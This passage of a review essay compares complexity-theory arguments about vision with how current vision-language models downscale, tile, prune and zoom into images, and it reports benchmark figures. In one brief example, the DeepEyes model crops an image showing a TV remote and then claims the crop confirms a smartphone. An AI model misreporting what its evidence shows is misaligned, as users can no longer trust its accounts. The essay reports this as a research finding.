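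A third benchmark gives a better idea of why models fail. For *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) generated tangles, mazes and scattered shapes that are hard to summarise in words, then had an image model redraw them as realistic scenes, such as ropes on driftwood. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, taking about half a minute per question. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered 9 of the 85 questions correctly. The test is small, and the models tested came before GPT-6 Astra.

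The results suggest that the number of layers is not the obstacle. If it were, models should manage short routes and fail on long ones, and written reasoning should help a great deal. On three tasks that required listing what lies along a route, models usually went wrong within the first one or two moves, and none completed a route in any of 18 runs. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased accuracy only from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent, while making each question nearly a hundred times more expensive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to get the right evidence out of the image. If so, a long chain of reasoning helps little because it starts from wrong information.

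Writing programs to analyse the image helped much more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went from 3.5 to 50.6 per cent when it could run its own code, and Qwen's score on BabyVision rose from 65.7 to 85.6 per cent. But programs that find edges or regions often fail on realistic textures, and the models didn't always detect the errors. In one maze, a program labelled a shadowed hedge as a path, and the model accepted the resulting route.

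None of these failures is evidence that the tasks are intractable. People do them in about half a minute, so they can't need more computation than a brain performs in that time. The models may lack suitable training, a sufficiently detailed representation of the image, or a good way to re-examine it.

### What Tsotsos said about deep learning

In 2017, after networks had become much better at recognising photographs, Tsotsos argued that graphics processors had only increased the size of image a system could handle in practice and had not made vision tractable. This is right as a point about complexity theory, since faster hardware doesn't change how the work grows with the number of pixels, P. But that growth determines how much a faster processor helps. If the work grows as 2ᴾ, a processor a thousand times faster can handle only ten more pixels. If it grows as P³·⁵, as in Tsotsos's reduced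 scheme, the processor can handle about seven times as many, and if it grows in proportion to P, a thousand times as many.

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, are close to the last case. A standard transformer's computation grows at most with the square of the number of image patches. Faster processors helped so much because these networks don't do an exponential search. Their success is evidence that many useful visual tasks don't require one, which is a stronger conclusion than Tsotsos drew.

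He also wrote that the image can't be as large as the human retina. A convolutional network could in principle process an image that large. One pixel for each of the retina's 97 million receptors would require about 97 times as much computation as a million-pixel image, although in practice many systems shrink or divide large images.

Tsotsos's complaint that most AI vision systems did only categorization was fair in 2017 but is out of date. GPT-6 Astra takes instructions in ordinary language, and Rasheed and colleagues tested it on 34 capabilities. It beat specialized systems at detecting objects (89.1 to 78.4) and outlining them (81.3 to 77.0). It did worse than they did at estimating body poses and depth, and much worse at identifying cell types in microscope images, where it scored 23.8, compared with 57.1 for a specialized system and 82.0 for people.

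Tsotsos's view that different tasks need different amounts of processing has held up better. Extra reasoning brought GPT-6 Astra up to the human level on spatial relations in flat images, and it counted better when it could use tools to mark each object first. On tasks it already did well, extra reasoning often made little difference. In Tsotsos's account, an executive controller decides how much effort to spend on a question, but in these tests the researchers chose the setting.

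### Is learning to behave like a person intractable?

Van Rooij has also applied complexity theory to machine learning. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. If the proof held, it would apply to everything people do, including seeing.

They imagine an engineer with an unlimited supply of examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer may use any learning method to find a program, up to a set length, that produces suitable behaviour. The program only has to beat random guessing by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as the descriptions of situations get longer, and the engineer only has to succeed some of the time.

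The proof starts from a problem about samples of yes-or-no questions with their answers. The task is to decide whether some short, fast program answers all the questions correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that a problem of this kind is hard, assuming that fast randomized algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems. If the engineer had a fast learning method, they could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat guessing, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second. The method would therefore solve a hard problem quickly, so it can't exist if the assumption holds.

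In an abstract of the work published by MathPsych, a mathematical psychology conference, van Rooij concludes that AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys" and give a distorted picture of human thinking.

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, objects that the proof changes its assumption about where the examples come from. The engineer's examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but Hirahara's samples can come from any source that a fast program can simulate. A method that learns from human examples might fail on those other samples, and then the last step of the proof doesn't work. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the same argument would imply that networks can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which they have done since 2012, and that no machine can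 learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128.

This objection is decisive against the claim about human behaviour. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every simple rule, but as Guerzhoy notes, researchers have known roughly that since the 1980s. Van Rooij has stressed that the samples must come from a source that a fast program can simulate, but this still allows answers produced by a cryptographic scrambling function, which are unlike anything people ordinarily do.

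A defender of the proof could reply that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, including scrambling functions, so some rules in human behaviour are impossible to learn. But the examples would normally include the person's written working, which could make the rule easy to learn. Leaving out the working makes the task harder for reasons that have little to do with being human-like. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable, only that this proof leaves the question open.

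### What would limit performance on real images

NP-hardness likewise does not determine how well a system performs on photographs. No theorem rules out a system that is right about 99.9 per cent of photographs but fails on line drawings built from logical formulas.

A hardness result would have to concern typical cases to show a limit on performance with real images. It would need a precise description of which images occur and how often, and a proof that no method with given resources can be right about more than a certain share of them. Some visual questions are probably hard in this sense. An example is whether the original text of an encrypted letter mentions a cat, given only a photograph of the encrypted version. With good encryption, any fast method would fail on nearly all such photographs, but people can't answer the question by looking either.

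For ordinary scenes, the first requirement is the harder one to meet. Natural images have a lot of structure that nobody has described completely, and a proof that ignores some of it may be about a harder problem than the one the network has to solve. A proof about learning would also have to account for what is built into the network. Convolutional networks, for example, have a built-in assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears, so they need fewer examples than a method that has to learn this.

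Yuille and Coughlan's analysis of road tracing comes close to what is needed, because it specifies how probable different roads and detector readings are. In their ultra regime, there is too little information for any network to find the road reliably, however large or well trained. This limit isn't computational, but it applies to typical images of the kind they described.

To establish a computational limit, someone would have to prove it for actual sizes. They might show, for example, that a network with 64 layers and a given number of units must fail to trace the rope in most pictures with 200 crossings, rather than only that fixed-depth networks fail on sufficiently long tangles. They would also have to account for written reasoning and tools, since a model that can return to the picture between steps is not limited to one pass.

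## How do current artificial vision systems limit what they process?

Tsotsos's argument is about any system with limited resources, so it should apply to machines too. Engineers have built several kinds of restriction into vision-language models, but most depend only on the size of the image, not on the question the model is asked. Widely used models have picked out parts of a picture to suit the question only since about 2025. They do this because processing fine detail takes a lot of computation, which is a weaker reason than intractability.

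### The cost of comparing every patch

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) turned an image into such a sequence by cutting it into square patches. Their network converts the pixels of each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers, and adds numbers that encode the patch's position. Self-attention in every layer then compares each token with every token in the sequence.

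Dividing a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 64 rows of 64 patches. That makes 4,096 tokens and about 16.8 million (4,096²) pairs of tokens. Doubling the image's width and height gives 16,384 tokens and 268 million pairs, 16 times as many. If every pixel were a token, even the smaller image would have about 1.1 trillion pairs.

This growth is quadratic, so the problem is formally tractable, unlike Tsotsos's brute-force search, in which the work doubles with every extra pixel. Designers can choose a higher resolution if they have enough computing power. The total arithmetic also grows somewhat more slowly than the number of pairs, because the rest of each layer handles tokens one at a time. In the smallest of Dosovitskiy's networks, which uses 768 numbers per token, comparing pairs takes more arithmetic than everything else combined only above about 4,600 tokens.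 Going from 1,024 to 2,048 pixels a side therefore increases the total arithmetic about tenfold.

OpenAI has raised the number of image patches its models can process. According to its guide for developers, GPT-5.2 takes at most 6,144 patches per image, each 32 by 32 pixels. GPT-5.5 takes up to 10,000 and GPT-6 Astra up to 30,000, which is about 31 million pixels. By default, GPT-6 Astra processes nearly any image within that limit at its original size. These increases would have been impossible if the work doubled with each extra patch.

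### Weighing everything, leaving nothing out

Despite its name, self-attention processes every token rather than selecting some of them. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it scores the token's query against every key, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of all the values. With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A low score reduces a token's influence but never removes it entirely. It also saves no computation, because the network has to calculate every score before it can assign the weights.

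Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that self-attention mainly makes similar image patches more alike. They tested five families of vision transformers on images in which one item differs from the rest. If self-attention picked out what matters, the odd item should have produced the strongest response, but the other items or the background generally did. Mehrani and Tsotsos add that these networks have no feedback, so goals can't affect how they process an image.

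In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) found that in many of these networks, early layers mostly draw on similar tokens, while later layers draw more on dissimilar ones, which can supply context. Grouping is therefore only part of what self-attention does. The networks that Mehrani and Tsotsos tested also received no question about the image. In a vision-language model, the words of the question are tokens in the same sequence as the image, so the attention weights can depend on the task. This does not reduce the number of tokens or the amount of computation.

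### Searching a crowded display

A network can find an odd item even if it doesn't stand out in the output of self-attention. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), Campbell and colleagues showed that the models in their main comparison always found a target with a unique colour, however many distractors surrounded it. Combinations of colour and shape were harder to find. Even among five objects, the models were right only about 90 per cent of the time, and they got worse as objects were added.

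Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, asked models which quarter of an image contained a target, with up to 99 distractors. OpenAI's GPT-4o found a digit of a unique colour 85 per cent of the time, however many distractors there were. Its accuracy fell as distractors were added when it had to find a 2 among 5s of the same colour, or a red 2 among red 5s and blue 2s. When the target was a circle that differed only in size, accuracy stayed level if it was much larger than the others, but fell as circles were added if it was only slightly larger. This fits the old finding that search gets harder as the target and distractors become more alike. The other models' results were less like people's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got slightly worse with more distractors even when the target had a unique colour, and Llama 3.2 did poorly in general.

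In *Human-Like Attention?*, the largest comparison with people, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) gave the same displays to 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models. The task was always to decide whether the display contained a plain yellow square (or a plain yellow cube, in the three-dimensional versions) among 4 to 256 items.

- When the target had a unique colour, the models were wrong less than 5 per cent of the time at every set size.
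- When the distractors differed from the target only in having a textured surface, the models missed about half of the targets in displays of 256 items.
- In conjunction searches with three kinds of distractor, the models' error rates reached 40 to 50 per cent in large displays, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

Conditions that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the two sets of error rates. But the errors differed. People were slower and more accurate on displays without a target. In the harder searches, the models tended to default to one answer, "present" in one type of conjunction search and "absent" in another.

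The models' accuracy falls as items are added, and it falls more for conjunctions than for a unique colour. Treisman explained a similar pattern by the need to attend to each item in turn. In the models, the pattern is not strong evidence of a missing resource because, as with the cueing experiments, an observer with unlimited capacity could produce it too. If such an observer mistakes 1 per cent of distractors for a conjunction target, it will report a false target in 92 per cent of displays with 256 distractors. If it confuses colours only once in 100,000 items, it will report a false target in 0.3 per cent of such displays. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the displays themselves would constrain any observer.

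Lost detail could also contribute. One of the three Google models, Gemma 3, normally condenses a picture into 256 tokens, which is one per item in the largest displays. This may preserve colour better than shape or texture. After training on 100 examples of finding a 2 among 5s or the reverse, GPT-4o improved substantially, even on displays with more distractors than any it had trained on, but it still didn't reach its accuracy for unique colours. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and answered without zooming in, so current ones may do better.

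### Six ways to process less

The table below compares six kinds of restriction on the same 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image, with patches 16 pixels wide. The settings are only examples.

| Method | Example | Tokens | Pairs per layer | What guides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | every patch with every other | 4,096 | 16.8 million | – |
| Downscaling | shrink to 512 × 512 | 1,024 | 1.0 million | image size |
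| Tiling | four separate 512 × 512 tiles | 4,096 | 4.2 million | image size |
| Local windows | compare within blocks of 8 × 8 patches | 4,096 | 0.3 million | nothing (fixed design) |
| Token pruning | drop half the tokens | 2,048 | 4.2 million | image content, sometimes also the question |
| Foveated sampling | full detail in the central quarter, half resolution elsewhere | 1,792 | 3.2 million | image or task, through the choice of where to look |
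| Cropping and zooming | a 512 × 512 overview and one crop of that size | 2,048 | 4.2 million | the question |

**Downscaling** is the simplest method. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that Claude shrinks an image until it satisfies two limits. For the models with the highest resolution, no side may exceed 2,576 pixels and the image may contain at most 4,784 patches of 28 by 28 pixels. This allows about 3.75 million pixels, so a photograph of 45 million pixels keeps about a twelfth of them. Claude shrinks the image by the same amount whether the task is to recognize a street or read a sign.

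OpenAI lets the user choose a level of detail. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6,000 × 6,000 pixel image would need 35,344 patches at its original size, which is over the limit, but only 2,500 when resized at the "high" setting. The user can choose a setting that suits the task, but the resizing then depends only on the image's dimensions.

**Tiling** cuts an image into large squares and handles each separately. For GPT-4o, OpenAI first shrinks the image to fit within 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, then shrinks it again if needed so that its shorter side is at most 768 pixels, and counts the 512-pixel tiles needed to cover it. A 1,024 × 1,024 image becomes 768 × 768 and needs four tiles. Tiling itself keeps the whole image and only avoids comparing patches in different tiles, though a later stage may still combine them.

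The Swin transformer of 2021 uses **local windows**, comparing each patch only with others in the same small window. The windows shift from layer to layer so that information can gradually spread across the image. The number of pairs compared then grows in proportion to the number of patches. These windows resemble Tsotsos's local receptive fields, and both are permanent parts of the design.

**Token pruning** drops tokens partway through the network. Yongming Rao and colleagues' DynamicViT (2021) uses small extra networks to score the tokens and discards the low-scoring ones in several stages. Its scores depend only on the image. Liang Chen and colleagues' FastV (2024) ranks the image tokens in a vision-language model by how much weight they receive from other tokens, and can discard half of them after the second layer. Those other tokens include the words of the question, so the task has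 some influence on the ranking. Both methods have to process every token through the first few layers before dropping any, and a dropped token can't return if it turns out to matter.

**Foveated sampling** imitates the eye by keeping fine detail only around one point. *Exploring a Specialized Eccentricity-Based Deep Neural Network Model* (Jain, 2025) describes one such network, eccNET, whose receptive fields get larger with distance from the point it is looking at. It receives a picture of the target along with the display, and moves its gaze as it searches. The loss of detail towards the edges is fixed, but the target helps determine where the network looks. Most vision-language models don't work this way.

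**Cropping and zooming** depends most directly on the task. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could zoom in on parts of an image while reasoning, as OpenAI's *Thinking with images* describes. Yasser and Abrams (2025), in *Giving Claude a Zoom Tool for Reading Fine Image Detail*, give the steps for Anthropic's models:

1. The model receives the question and a copy of the image that fits its limits.
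2. If something is too small to read, the model requests a rectangle by giving the coordinates of its corners.
3. A program cuts that rectangle out of the full-resolution original and enlarges it as far as the limits allow.
4. The enlarged crop joins the conversation, and the model either requests another or answers.

This is selection in Tsotsos's sense, and it is more like moving one's eyes than like anything in a single feedforward pass. It differs from a robot's search because the model can find only what is already in the original image.

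### Does zooming in save work?

Several benchmarks test whether models can find small details in large images. V* has 191 crowded photographs that average 2,246 × 1,582 pixels, according to *SenseNova-MARS* (2025). HR-Bench has 200 questions about much larger images, in 8K and 4K versions. As *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) explains, the 4K version shows only a crop that still contains the answer, so the benchmark's makers have already narrowed down where the model must look. O3-Bench, from *InSight-o3* (2025), has questions about maps and charts that require evidence from several places.

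Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a harder benchmark in *ViRA*. They took photographs of 24 to 108 megapixels and edited one small object in each to make three versions. In one set, a woman holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote, depending on the version. A model solves the set only if it answers correctly for all three, so a plausible guess isn't enough. The edited object typically covers less than 0.01% of the photograph.

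The next table gives their results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, with and without a zoom tool. They capped every view, including the crops, at either 1 megapixel or the model's maximum of 16.8.

| Benchmark | 1 megapixel, no zoom | 1 megapixel, zoom | Maximum, no zoom | Maximum, zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 74.9% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 90.6% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 64.9% | 76.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
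| HR-Bench 8K | 60.2% | 70.6% | 79.2% | 77.1% |
| O3-Bench | 27.2% | 34.5% | 53.3% | 45.2% |
| ViRA-Bench (whole sets) | 2.2% | 26.2% | 12.2% | 34.6% |

At 1 megapixel, zooming improved scores on every benchmark. At the maximum resolution, it lowered scores slightly on HR-Bench and by eight points on O3-Bench. One possible reason is that zooming mostly recovers detail removed by downscaling, and there is less to recover at full size. A question that depends on several regions also gives the model more chances to zoom in on the wrong one. Better models lose less, and at the maximum resolution the larger Qwen3.8-27B gained a point on O3-Bench and about five on the 8K version of HR-Bench. Scores on the older benchmarks also have little room left to rise, with Lin's ViRA-27B at 97.6 per cent on V*.

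Accuracy alone doesn't show whether selection saves computation. For ViRA-Bench, Lin and colleagues also counted the tokens each model read and wrote across all three versions of a photograph.

| Model | Largest view (megapixels) | Zoom | Sets solved | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.8 | no | 12.2% | 49,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 | yes | 21.1% | 16,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.8 | yes | 34.6% | 136,000 |
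| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.8 | no | 22.3% | 50,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.5 | yes | 26.5% | 27,000 |
| ViRA-27B | 0.5 | yes | 64.0% | 50,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.8 | yes | 63.3% | 86,000 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4 | yes | 55.6% | 70,000 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 30.7 | yes | 26.6% | 723,000 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for selection, because the same model solved nearly twice as many sets with small views and a zoom tool while using a third of the tokens. The number of comparisons fell even more, from 268 million pairs for one photograph at the maximum size (about 16,400 tokens) to at most 28 million with small views (about 5,300 tokens per photograph over all turns). ViRA-27B at half a megapixel solved almost three times as many sets as Qwen3.8-27B did at full size without zooming, and used as many tokens. Much of that difference comes from extra training, because Qwen3.8-27B solved only 26.5 per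 cent with the same small views and tool.

Zooming can also make an answer far more expensive, because each crop adds tokens and the model may take many crops. Yasser and Abrams report tests from July 2026 on Chartography, a set of 100 questions about dense charts. A zoom tool raised Claude Fable 5's score from 29 to 73 per cent, but the average cost per question rose from $0.08 to $0.95. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 13 to 44 per cent, and its average cost from $0.02 to $0.64.

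The chart in the demonstration was small enough for Claude to receive at full size, so zooming was not making up for downscaling. Claude was asked which of two lines was higher at one point. The lines were about 8 pixels apart, less than a third of the width of a patch. Claude answered wrongly in 36 of 40 attempts without the zoom tool and correctly in all 40 with it. Enlarging the region added no information, but it spread the lines over many more patches, giving them a larger share of the processing. Selection reduces the amount of processing in Tsotsos's formula, whereas Claude used it here to process one region more extensively.

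Processing the whole image in more detail can make a model perform worse. When Lin and colleagues raised the limit for GPT-6-Luna from 4 to 30.7 megapixels, it used ten times as many tokens and solved fewer than half as many sets. They don't identify the cause, but interference from irrelevant material is a reasonable suspicion, since the model had more detail than before and didn't run out of time.

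In another of their examples, DeepEyes, a model trained to zoom, made a crop of the photograph of the woman that included the whole TV remote, then wrote that the crop confirmed she was holding a smartphone. When the researchers gave it the same crop in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote". A zoom tool adds the crop to a conversation that still contains the whole photograph and whatever the model has already concluded from it, whereas Selective Tuning suppresses the surroundings of the selected item.

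Lin and colleagues think the usual training encourages this, because it rewards a correct guess as much as a correct reading. Their method gives extra credit for a right answer when the model also tends to be right about the other versions of the photograph. At maximum resolution, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 63.3 per cent of the sets, compared with 58.7 per cent for one trained on each version separately. Both models zoomed in on the object equally often, but the one trained with the new method read it correctly more often.
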